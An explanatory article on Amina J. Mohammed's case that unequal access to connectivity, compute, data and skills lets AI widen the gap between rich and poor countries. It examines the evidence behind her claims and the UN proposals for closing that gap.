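# Amina J. Mohammed on the digital and AI divide between nations

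## Who Amina Mohammed is and how her argument developed

Amina J. Mohammed is a Nigerian diplomat and former environment minister who has been Deputy Secretary-General of the United Nations, its second-highest post, since February 2017. She argues that artificial intelligence will widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless poorer countries gain the internet access, computing power, data and skills needed to use it. She has made parts of this case since at least 2019, though the early versions differ quite a bit from the later ones.

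### Career and office

Born in England and raised in Nigeria, Mohammed first worked on the design of schools and hospitals, according to allAfrica's *My Plans After UN Job* (2026). She joined the UN in 2012 as special adviser to Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, to plan development policy for the years after 2015. According to the UN Sustainable Development Group, which she now chairs, she led the process behind the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015, to be met by 2030. She then served as environment minister under President Muhammadu Buhari from November 2015 until early 2017, when she returned to New York as deputy to António Guterres.

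Her part in the SDGs explains a lot about how she talks about AI. In speech after speech, she judges a technology by how it could help or harm the goals, and she returns to the 2030 deadline. She says very little about how AI systems work internally.

Her office gives her influence but little power to command. She can convene governments and companies and press them in public. Through the UN Sustainable Development Group, which brings together the UN bodies that work on development, she can also coordinate the UN's country teams. Each team is made up of the UN agencies working in a given country and is led by a resident coordinator. In one week of February 2026, she was scheduled to deliver a keynote in Abuja, meet Nigerian officials, attend the African Union summit in Addis Ababa and co-chair a dialogue there on sustainable development, according to the United Nations' *Amina J. Mohammed*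 (2026) page.

As deputy secretary-general, Mohammed can bring governments together, but she cannot bind them to anything or raise taxes, so results depend largely on who takes part, and money has to come from donors. In September 2023, in *Used Responsibly, Digital Technologies Can Be Catalysts of Economic, Social, Societal Transformation*, she announced a new "window" for digital projects in the Joint SDG Fund, which finances work on the goals inside countries. The European Union was the first funder of the window, and in the same speech she had to appeal for others to fill the fund as a whole. Later that month she told reporters she was disappointed that Joe Biden was the only head of state from the Security Council's five permanent members to attend that year's General Assembly. She said there might have been more "tangible" commitments if the others had come, as reported in Arab News'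 *AI needs ‘guardrails’* (2023).

### The terms and the argument

The digital divide is the gap between people or countries that have usable internet access, devices and skills and those that do not. The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, adapt, use and oversee AI systems. A country can have most of its people online and still have almost no compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. UN speakers often use "capacity-building" to mean helping a country gain the skills, institutions, data and equipment to do something for itself. They use "the Global South" to mean the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

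Mohammed does not always keep the digital and AI divides apart. In the UN Sustainable Development Group's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, a 2024 speech, she asked for fairer access to data and computing resources and then warned against letting "the digital divide" widen. The distinction still matters because laying cable and building data centres are different jobs with different costs.

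Across her speeches, Mohammed argues that AI can speed up progress on health, education, energy and other SDGs. Countries need connectivity, computing power, suitable data and trained people to benefit, but a handful of companies in very few countries hold most of the capacity. Without intervention, the gains go to those already ahead, while harms such as lost jobs and biased systems also reach people who had no say in building the technology. She concludes that poorer countries need investment, training and shared technology. She also argues that countries should work out the rules together, with the UN as the meeting place, because no single government or company should set them for everyone else.

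Someone could accept some of these steps and reject others, for example by agreeing that compute is badly concentrated but doubting that the UN is the right body to address it. On that last step, Mohammed is also arguing for her own institution. She may still be right, but that is a reason to look for evidence from outside the UN.

### From automation to access, 2019 to 2021

Mohammed made an early version of this argument in September 2019, at a UN event on AI and the SDGs that Google had helped to stage. Her main example, in the text published in AI for Good's *Advancing the global goals with artificial intelligence*, was a drone that plants seeds. It could turn a subsistence farmer into an entrepreneur with a surplus to sell, but a dozen such drones on a larger farm across the street could put hundreds of people out of work. She said that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa a lost job might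 lead to deaths, and that it was important to ask whom AI was empowering before deploying it.

Her main worry at this point was what AI would do to poor communities once it reached them. She saw three jobs for the UN: using AI in its own work, mostly for prediction; supporting digital public goods, meaning software, data and content that anyone may freely use and adapt; and bringing parties together to help develop legal and ethical frameworks. She did not bring up compute or which countries could build AI systems.

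A year later, during the pandemic, Mohammed raised the idea of countries falling behind. In *Deputy Secretary-General's video message*, sent to another event on AI and the SDGs in 2020, she said Covid-19 had shown that countries had to advance their technology, and their ability to make policy about it, "if they are not to be left behind". She applied the same lesson to AI, which she said could speed up progress on the SDGs through better decisions and more efficient use of resources, or could perpetuate bias and inequality. She called capacity-building essential, "particularly in poorer countries", and pointed to Guterres's plan for an advisory body on global AI cooperation. He later appointed one, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published its final report in September 2024.

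The message supports only limited conclusions because it is short and AI was one of many topics. Digital Watch's *Accelerating progress towards the SDGs with AI* (2020), an account of a UN event that September, reports that she put social protection, peace, education, health, finance, gender equality and the climate ahead of technology, though she expected technology's role to be "paramount".

Mohammed's fullest early statement of her case on inequality is about the internet. In April 2021, in *With Almost Half of World’s Population Still Offline*, she told the General Assembly that 3.7 billion people had no internet access, most of them women and most of them in developing countries. "Without decisive action," she warned, the digital divide would become "the new face of inequality". She argued that as schools, employers and clinics move online, people who stay offline are worse off each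 year, even if nothing else in their lives changes. This had just happened in a severe form during the pandemic, when people without a connection got no remote lessons, work or health care. By this reasoning, the divide can do more damage even while the number of people offline falls, so a falling number does not by itself refute her forecast.

Mohammed also said in the speech that global discussions of digital issues often fail to represent the Global South because the divide runs between developed and developing countries. Being offline therefore limits people's say in those discussions as well as their access to services. She wanted a "global townhall" at the UN and said that "no single country or company, by itself" should steer the digital future. She thought companies would welcome some of this because they were looking for minimum global norms on matters such as online incitement and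 the use of private data.

Mohammed mentioned AI only twice in the speech, once alongside blockchain and once when she said that managing it, like connecting everyone, was too big a task to leave to governments or technology companies alone. She singled out Giga, a UN effort to connect every school in the world to the internet, and digital birth registration, which gives people a legal identity. Quoting the "new face of inequality" line as a warning about AI stretches its meaning.

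### Guardrails, then capacity: 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, AI was widely discussed at the General Assembly's fringe events but did not yet dominate Mohammed's prepared speeches. When she announced the digital fund window that month, she talked first about connectivity and gave AI one line, about predicting public health crises.

She was more pointed at a discussion in New York a few days later. According to GZERO Media's *Staving off "the dark side" of artificial intelligence*, she said that AI's potential benefits were enormous and "so is the dark side". She worried that a lack of good leadership would mean losing a chance to close social divides. "Where there is leadership, there's not much power," she said, a description that also fits her own job. She added that those who did have power were struggling to lead.

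At her press briefing on 26 September she discussed "guardrails", meaning protections that would let countries use AI for health, industry, cities and education without the harm. Arab News quoted her as saying that "everyone's saying" the UN was the place to discuss them. As evidence, she cited the 14 speakers who had raised AI in that year's general debate and the large numbers of experts who had attended side meetings. This is fair evidence of interest in the subject but weak evidence that the UN should host the discussion, because people who travel to the General Assembly are not a neutral sample.

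A year later she shared a stage with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Their remarks are easy to confuse in GZERO Media's write-up, *Ian Bremmer and Amina Mohammed on the promise and peril of AI*. Bremmer said "AI is your opportunity" and stressed capacity-building, standards and representation for the Global South. Mohammed was warier, saying "It's really exciting, it's scary, and we're not ready," and she pressed for investment, proper infrastructure and checks and balances. Both GZERO pieces are brief and mostly paraphrase, so they are better evidence of her mood than of her detailed views.

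Mohammed set out her argument in detail in her prepared speeches of 2024, where she shifted her focus from internet access to AI capacity. She now asked for data, computing resources and technology transfer. In her *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation* that September, she spoke of an "AI capacity gap" and of capacities concentrated in a few companies and even fewer countries. The same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance that she could then cite.

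She had made much of this argument before. Since 2019 she had described AI as both a help and a danger to the SDGs, worried first about people who were already poor, and wanted the UN to convene the discussion. She had raised capacity-building in 2020 and objected in 2021 to one country or company doing the steering. Her list of the ingredients of AI capacity was new, and it introduced a different kind of problem. A programme to connect every school is finished once they are all connected, but how much AI capacity is enough depends on what the leading countries have, so a country can improve every year and still fall further behind.

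Mohammed's later worry about AI is also in tension with her earlier one. In 2019 she saw much of the danger in AI reaching poor communities and destroying jobs. By 2024 she put more weight on AI's benefits failing to reach them, though she still raised the point about jobs and paired it with a call for retraining. Both worries can be justified at once, as her own drone example shows, because everything in it depends on who owns the drones. But spreading AI faster addresses only the later worry and could make the earlier one worse.

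Two Google executives spoke at the 2020 event that Digital Watch covered, and Microsoft sponsored the GZERO series. This fits Mohammed's belief that the private sector has to be part of the answer. It also means that some of the firms she has in mind when she complains of concentrated power help pay for the events where she speaks.

### 2025, 2026 and the end of her term

In 2025 Mohammed addressed the divide in Africa, her home continent. At an Africa Day meeting in July, UN News (2025) reported, she told delegates that the continent must "bet on youth", with more than 850 million young Africans expected by 2050. The same story reported that 34 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men in Africa used the internet in 2024, against 65 and 70 per cent worldwide. Gatekeepers News' *UN Deputy SG Urges Africa To Take Ownership Of Technological Challenges* (2025) reports that she also warned African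 defence chiefs in Abuja that insurgent groups were taking up new technologies, and urged African governments to take ownership of the problem instead of staying passive. Here she places some of the responsibility on the governments that the divide hurts, which she does less often in speeches to the whole UN membership.

The evidence for Mohammed's own views on AI comes mainly from 2024 and 2025, as her public remarks from 2026 are mostly about other subjects. In February 2026 she spoke in Abuja on democratic governance, climate action and economic growth, and in the spring she gave GZERO Media an interview on diplomacy and the conflict in the Middle East. On 26 June the UN announced at a briefing that she would travel to Cairo and then to Germany, London and Geneva for meetings on the SDGs and AI. The itinerary is a little uncertain because its source, Citizen Portal's *UN announces senior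 humanitarian appointments and launches counter‑terrorism week* (2026), is an AI-generated summary. Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in early July, but the four priorities announced there (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency) came from Guterres (IISD, 2026).

Guterres has been much more vocal than Mohammed this year. In November he warned that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing its risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The warning and the proposal are his, though Mohammed works for him and may well agree.

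Mohammed and Guterres both leave office on 31 December 2026. In July Mohammed denied that she was seeking to become Secretary-General and said a woman from Latin America or the Caribbean could fill the post, according to Xinhua's *UN deputy chief denies intention of running for next secretary-general* (2026). In September she told an interviewer that she was going home to Nigeria, would not consider public office there, and hoped to use her UN networks to help the country and the continent, allAfrica reported. It is unclear who will take over her brief, because the Secretary-General appoints the deputy and, as of 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on any of the eight candidates for Secretary-General, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree, as Massoud (2026)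 pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*.

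## How unequal access to AI could widen the gap between countries

Mohammed argued most fully that unequal access to AI could widen the gap between countries in two 2024 speeches, one to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and one to a September meeting on AI capacity-building organised by China and Zambia. Her points form a causal chain, though she never presents them as one. In her account, a few companies and countries hold most of the capacity and the rest lack the means to catch up, so the gains go mostly to those "already way ahead" while much of the harm falls elsewhere. Some of these links have much stronger evidence than others.

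In the ECOSOC speech, which the UN Sustainable Development Group published, Mohammed also said that handing out existing tools would not be enough to rescue the SDGs, because current models and data sets have "bias and discrimination baked into them". She wanted more locally generated data and more diverse teams building the models. She also wanted lifelong learning for vulnerable groups, so that people could use AI to find new work instead of waiting for it to replace them.

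At the China–Zambia meeting, Mohammed said that the leaders of the dominant companies were "exclusively men", that their algorithms risked reinforcing gender and geographic biases, and that too many girls lacked the schooling that could lead to a career in AI. Her claim about men was about right for the chief executives of the leading model developers in 2024, though Lisa Su was running AMD, which makes AI chips. The link Mohammed drew between male leaders and biased algorithms is loose, and weaker than her point about schooling, because much of the bias comes from training data that a female chief executive would inherit too.

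### Connectivity

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard figures on internet use. ITU (2026) estimated in November that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, were online and 2 billion were not.

UN leaders have publicly given different figures for the share of people who are offline. In an April speech, *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development*, ITU head Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that one in four people was offline. In July Guterres told an audience in Shanghai that "one-third of humanity" was offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres*. A quarter is correct, and Guterres's figure overstates the current total by more than 700 million people. A third was a fair rounding of ITU's first estimate for 2024, which had 68 per cent of people online, as reported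 in Nairametrics' *Only 38% of Africa's population used internet in 2024* (2025). But ITU (2025) later revised that year's offline count to 2.3 billion people, or about 28 per cent. Loose rounding has probably kept the older fraction in use. For example, Giga's *Global Digital Development* (2025) puts three-quarters of the world online and "about one-third" offline within two sentences.

When Mohammed spoke to the General Assembly in 2021 she put the number offline at 3.7 billion, so the global gap has narrowed a lot. The gap between rich and poor countries is still very wide on ITU's 2026 estimates:

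| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of the world's population has at least 3G coverage, so roughly seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had the device, money, skills or interest. Cost is a large part of the problem. In the least developed countries, the UN's list of the poorest and most vulnerable economies, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average income, three times the 2 per cent that ITU treats as affordable.

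Progress in those countries is quick in percentage terms but starts from a low base. A separate report, ITU (2025), put the share of their people online at 34 per cent, with growth of 7.4 per cent a year. Even at that rate, they would need about 14 years to reach today's level in rich countries.

Africa is the least connected of ITU's regions, with 36 per cent of people online in 2025, including 40 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. The figures for men and women are lower than the 2024 figures that UN delegates discussed with Mohammed in July 2025 (45 and 34 per cent), probably because ITU revises its old estimates as better data come in, rather than because of a fall in internet use. The gender gap that worries Mohammed is wider in Africa than worldwide, where 79 per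 cent of men and 74 per cent of women are online.

### Compute

Mohammed's claim about concentration is her best supported. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

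AI needs compute for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer queries. Training is the more expensive of the two. Bogdan-Martin said in April that 33 countries had AI compute good enough for inference within their borders and only 24 had enough for training. She also said that none of the top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and that the Global South held under 10 per cent of data-centre capacity. Those last two claims are hard to reconcile with the panel's figure for China unless she was excluding China. UN speakers often exclude it without saying so, which makes the South look weaker, or more uniform, than it is.

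Neto (2025), speaking for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*, put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at under 2 per cent. The continent has about 18 per cent of the world's people. The capacity figure measures digital infrastructure in general, since data centres also store files, run websites and process payments, and it includes a lot of equipment that is no use for AI.

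GeekWire (2026), reporting a talk by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, put the number of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, at fewer than 1,000 for all of Africa. The figure covers only GPUs available to researchers and developers for training models on local-language data. It excludes chips that companies and governments keep for their own use and any that Africans rent abroad. Neither Neto nor the GeekWire article explains the counting method.

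One team with a thousand good GPUs could adapt existing models to African languages or train small ones, but a thousand is few for 54 countries to share. Neto also said that only 5 per cent of African AI innovators had the computing power they needed. That figure is closer to Mohammed's question, though it depends on what people say they need.

### Skills and data

Mohammed's "bet on youth" speech in July 2025 was mostly about skills. UN News' *‘Bet on youth’ to realise Africa’s digital potential, UN deputy chief says* cites the UN report under discussion that day, which found that 98 per cent of Africans under 18 do not complete school with even basic skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Since most people under 18 have not finished school yet, this presumably means that about one child in fifty is on course to leave school with those skills.

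Mohammed asked for investment in science education "now", and for digital infrastructure to connect talented people with opportunities. But a child who starts primary school in 2026 will finish secondary school in about 2038, eight years after the SDG deadline. Retraining adults is quicker, and she had called for that at ECOSOC.

There is little evidence on AI skills. Gill (2025), in *Opening Statement at ECOSOC Special Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*, said that 86 per cent of women across 52 African countries reported lacking basic proficiency in AI. He gave no figure for African men or for women elsewhere, so the number suggests a low level of skill, but we can't use it to measure any gap.

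A less obvious shortage is of text for training AI in some languages. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. Its English training data contain almost every word and construction thousands of times, in many settings. In a language with little digital text, many words appear only a few times or not at all, so the model predicts less accurately. Training on languages with more text helps a bit, because some patterns carry over, but the model's writing then tends to contain translated phrasing and foreign assumptions.

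Speakers of small languages can also pay more to use AI models and get worse answers. Models break text into fragments, using a scheme that suits the languages most common in their training data, so a sentence in Amharic or Yoruba usually takes more fragments than its English equivalent. Companies that sell access to models generally charge by the fragment.

The United Nations panel found that AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or so languages, although more than 1,000 now have the social, digital and data foundations to be properly included. It also found that models are more likely to produce unsafe outputs in languages with little machine-readable text. Safeguards may also miss local forms of misuse, such as an East African mobile money scam conducted in a local language. These points give reasonable support to Mohammed's warning about adopting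 current models as they are.

### How much there is to gain

Lack of access to AI matters only if AI is useful. Mohammed told the China–Zambia meeting that "recent studies" show AI can help accelerate nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs, but she did not name the studies. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page makes the same claim in almost the same words, also without citing a study.

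The likely source is Vinuesa and colleagues (2020), *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*. A group of experts looked for published evidence on each of the 169 targets under the 17 goals and judged whether AI could help or hinder it. They concluded that AI could help with 134 targets (79 per cent) and hinder 59 (35 per cent). These counts total 193, so at least 24 targets must be in both groups.

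If her 80 per cent figure comes from that paper, Mohammed referred to goals where the paper counted targets, and she left out the hindrances it found. The paper was also four years old by then and predated ChatGPT. More importantly, a target counts towards the 134 however small AI's help might be, so the 80 per cent measures how widely AI might be relevant, not how much it would speed up progress.

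Forecasts of AI's economic benefits are no more reliable. Neto said that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 10 per cent of the benefit going to the Global South outside China. The total matches a 2017 forecast by the accountancy firm PwC. A forecast that old is a poor basis for predicting how the gains will be divided.

According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with about 5 per cent in many low-income countries. UNDP also reports that nearly 70 per cent of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries. These figures are compatible because developing countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, and the category includes India and Brazil as well as Chad. The lag is worst in the poorest countries, which is hard to see when the Global South is treated as a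 single group.

The trend seems to support Mohammed's view. Bogdan-Martin said adoption of generative AI was growing nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South.

### Who carries the risks

The job-loss part of the argument has the least evidence. The United Nations panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and effects near zero in Denmark. Both countries are rich, and the panel says that economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, so there is little evidence about workers such as call-centre staff in Lagos. Rich countries might well lose jobs first, since more of their people do office work that AI can do.

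Losing a job does more harm where people have little social protection. UN News reported from the July 2025 meeting that in 2023 only 19 per cent of people in Africa had any form of it, such as health insurance or a pension, compared with 53 per cent worldwide. Mohammed argued there that this kind of protection lets societies "take risks, innovate and grow". This gives her a better argument than the one about numbers of jobs, because the poorest would suffer most even if AI displaced the same share of workers everywhere. UNDP also estimates that women's employment is nearly twice as exposed to AI as men's, though exposure includes jobs that AI will change but not eliminate.

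In a 2025 speech to African defence chiefs in Abuja, she described another uneven risk. She said that insurgents were using "new technologies and improvised explosive devices to wreak havoc", and that lies spread online were undermining elections and turning neighbours against each other, as Gatekeepers News reported. She compared social media with the radio broadcasts that had once helped to "ignite genocide". Her remark about insurgents does not mention AI, so it is weak evidence that they are using it. But her concern could easily extend to AI, because an armed group needs only one working tool, while a government needs trained staff, functioning institutions and some public trust to defend against it. The scientific panel likewise judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because its capacity to respond is limited.

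Mohammed warned military leaders about AI, but in the same speech she said it was already helping to find food shortages, predict displacement from climate shocks and clear landmines, and might soon help to spot unrest before it turned violent. Governments could also use tools that spot unrest to monitor their opponents.

### Does cheap AI solve the problem?

The compute figures could all be correct and still matter less than Mohammed suggests. A country may be able to use AI without its own GPUs, just as it can charge a phone from an imported battery without its own power station.

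Falling prices make this objection plausible. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. The decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a given level of ability is two years old. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10-fold a year, but the objection is just as strong at that rate.

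Countries can also download capable models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best model on public sale. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, but a hospital or a tax office can do a great deal with a model three months behind the best one on sale. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on an ordinary consumer GPU are a year or less behind the frontier.

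Some applications need no connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the handset, without a signal. Gill told ECOSOC about a field test in Benin of a mobile ultrasound system that needs no laboratory and detected tuberculosis with 93 per cent sensitivity.

This seriously weakens the simplest version of Mohammed's argument, that poor countries miss out on AI because they have no data centres, but it has much less effect on the rest of her argument.

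The best downloadable models are free to copy, but running them takes a lot of computing hardware. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the stored numbers that make up a model (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, over forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. Moonshot, the company that makes Kimi, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The hardware can be abroad, which is fine for many purposes, but then users need a good connection and a supplier who will not cut them off.

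Using AI also depends on electricity, which does not get 13 times cheaper each year. Even a farmer using a model small enough to run on a phone needs to charge the phone. The United Nations panel lists a reliable energy supply among the conditions for attracting private investment in local computing, and the World Bank has estimated that close to 600 million Africans lack electricity.

The price estimates also come from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. A steep fall in the price of answering physics questions in English is not evidence of a similar fall for advising a nurse in Hausa, and lower prices help little if the model is bad at Hausa and gives wrong answers.

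Anyone with a browser can use several chatbots for free, yet AI use in many low-income countries is still around 5 per cent. Connectivity explains only part of this, because internet use is about three times higher in rich countries than in poor ones, while AI use is about 13 times higher on UNDP's figures. By a rough calculation, in the rich countries where AI use is highest, seven in ten internet users use AI, compared with perhaps one in six in low-income countries. UNDP chose striking cases, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, something besides price and internet access must be holding people back.

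The panel gives a fairly persuasive account of what that might be. It separates access, which means being able to use a tool, from adoption, which means making it part of how people work and takes skills, data, money and changes to the way an organisation runs. Among teachers who do not use AI, for instance, the most common reason is a lack of knowledge and skills. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and thousands of patients kept their sight because an existing care network could treat them. In a district with no eye clinic, the same software would mostly detect disease that patients could not get treated there. When the panel's report came out, Gill said in a United Nations (2026) release that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

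This suggests that a country's need for compute depends on what it is trying to do. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a panel member who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, said in Global Issues' *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026) that African countries should first ask which problems they want to solve, then work out the technology, data and infrastructure. His employer sells cloud computing, but the advice seems sound. An eye-screening programme may need clinics and nurses far more than GPUs, whereas a country that wants a good speech model in its own languages will need recordings, engineers and a lot of computing time.

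## What she wants built and who would pay

If poor countries lack skills, data and working institutions as well as hardware, they need more than chips, and Mohammed's 2024 proposals reflect this. She asked ECOSOC for technology transfer, locally generated data and training. At the China–Zambia meeting she added linked AI centres, digital public goods and networks for sharing expertise. She gave most of these a sentence or less, so the details of how they would work have to come from other people's plans.

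### The remedies

Training data are worth pooling because copying them costs almost nothing. If a university in Mali records and transcribes a thousand hours of Bambara, everyone building speech software for the language can use the recordings. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in November that data and their governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also found that a team can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented compute and well-chosen local data. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which works in roughly this way, began in 2019 with no funding and now aims to build tools for 50 of Africa's most spoken languages, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026).

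Mohammed wants pooled data to be open to "everyone who needs them". That would presumably include the few companies she worries about, which have the most compute to exploit it. Bambara speakers might get a better chatbot, but a Malian start-up hoping to sell them one could lose its only advantage. A restrictive licence would protect the start-up, but the data would no longer be a digital public good in the usual sense. She did not say in either speech which she would choose.

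Expertise is harder to pool, because an engineer can only be in one country at a time. This is part of the case for linked AI centres. One centre might have a computing cluster, another a collection of labelled medical scans and a third the people who know how to train a model on them. Rebeca Grynspan made a similar argument about hardware as head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* quotes her as saying that "maybe we cannot reproduce the infrastructure needed for AI in every country", but that countries can share it. UNCTAD has proposed a shared facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. Members would have to agree on who gets computing time, and a country that has to wait for it may decide that it wants its own machines.

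Technology transfer is the vaguest item on Mohammed's list, and she did not tell ECOSOC which technology she meant or on what terms. Guterres described two versions in UN (2025), his report to the General Assembly on paying for AI capacity-building. In Nepal, an organisation called Possible trained community health workers in AI-assisted diagnosis, installed open-source health records and set up telehealth hubs with donated equipment. He also suggested that companies could offer services at cost or below market rates, including credits for computing time, in exchange for access to new markets and talent. The Nepalese workers keep their skills and software when the project ends, whereas users of computing credits may have to pay full price or start again elsewhere once the credits run out.

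For training, Mohammed wanted governments to teach their own officials about AI and retrain the wider workforce. Guterres's report says that more than 87 per cent of graduates of a German government course for officials had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This can't mean one strategy per graduate, since each country needs only one, and the report does not say how many officials would have worked on a strategy without the course. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries. In September 2026 the UN launched a programme that guides governments through writing a costed strategy, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026) page. But many countries that have a strategy still lack a clear plan for carrying it out.

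### The three Advisory Body proposals

At the China–Zambia meeting, Mohammed listed three proposals that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had published the week before. The body's members served in a personal capacity, according to its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), so none of them could commit a government or company to paying.

**The capacity development network** would give researchers and social entrepreneurs, especially in developing countries, access to expertise, training data and computing through linked centres. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, it would also offer online courses for university students and fellowships in universities and technology companies. This proposal has moved furthest. In July 2026 Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to a UN-supported network (Guterres 2026, *Technology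 that will shape the future of humanity*). He did not say how much computing time, data or money the centres would share. Nominating a centre requires little of a country, so the number of nominations is a poor guide to what a researcher in Malawi will be able to use.

**The global fund** would pay for a minimum level of AI capacity in the countries that have the least. Guterres's report sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 4, "AI developers". The fund would start with tier 0, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and private investors see little return. It would aim to move a group of countries to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has a national strategy, some basic compute in universities or government, and a small pool of specialists running early projects in areas such as health and farming. A committee of donors,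 UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund's decisions, and independent experts would assess the projects.

The fund has had a slow start. Guterres put the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion in July 2025 and then promised to consult governments and possible funders, according to a United Nations transcript. In Delhi in February 2026, he said the target was $3 billion (Guterres, 2026, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). In July he said his recommendations for the fund would come "soon". On 23 November, five weeks before he leaves office, allAfrica still described the fund as something he had proposed. He named no donor on any of these occasions, and there is no sign of a public pledge.

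The UN's *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the financing promise in the Global Digital Compact, lists only one milestone, submitting the report, and marks it as completed.

**The global data framework** would set common standards for AI training data, including records of where the data came from, and would include a repository of data sets and models useful for the SDGs. Mohammed said it would help local AI ecosystems flourish. It has made the least visible progress of the three. When Guterres asked governments in July for their "full support", he named the network and the fund but not a data framework. That is a pity if the scientific panel is right about data, because standards and a repository should cost far less than computing clusters.

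### Her argument about finance

Mohammed's fullest recent statement on funding is about development in general. Mohammed (2025), in *Deputy Secretary-General, at High-level Political Forum's Africa Day, Says Investment Crucial*, called finance the "widest gap" between Africa and the SDGs. Without finance, she said, "schools don't get built, clinics stay empty, and peace remains out of reach". She blamed the gap on high borrowing costs, heavy debts and a financial system that is "too slow, too narrow, and too risk averse".

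Borrowing costs matter a great deal for anything expensive to build. A $100 million loan repaid over ten years costs about $13 million a year at 5 per cent interest and nearly $18 million at 12 per cent. A data centre that would cover its costs in Portugal could therefore lose money in Ghana, even with the same customers. Repayments on old debts make this worse by using up tax revenue that could have paid for the project directly.

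Mohammed's point about risk-averse lenders explains the difficulties of countries with projects that could earn money, but it is less relevant to many of the poorest countries. According to Guterres's report, tier 0 and tier 1 countries struggle to get private loans at all because the expected returns are too low for the risk. A cheaper loan does little for a public data set that will never earn anything. Such projects need grants or tax revenue.

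In early 2026, Mohammed told a UN forum on partnerships that developing countries were short of more than $4 trillion a year for the SDGs (Mohammed, 2026, *Deputy Secretary-General's remarks at the 2026 ECOSOC Partnership Forum*). She spoke about water, hunger, housing and electricity but did not mention AI. She said that closing the gaps "will not happen through statements" and called for partnerships led by the countries themselves, with enough money and public information about who is doing what.

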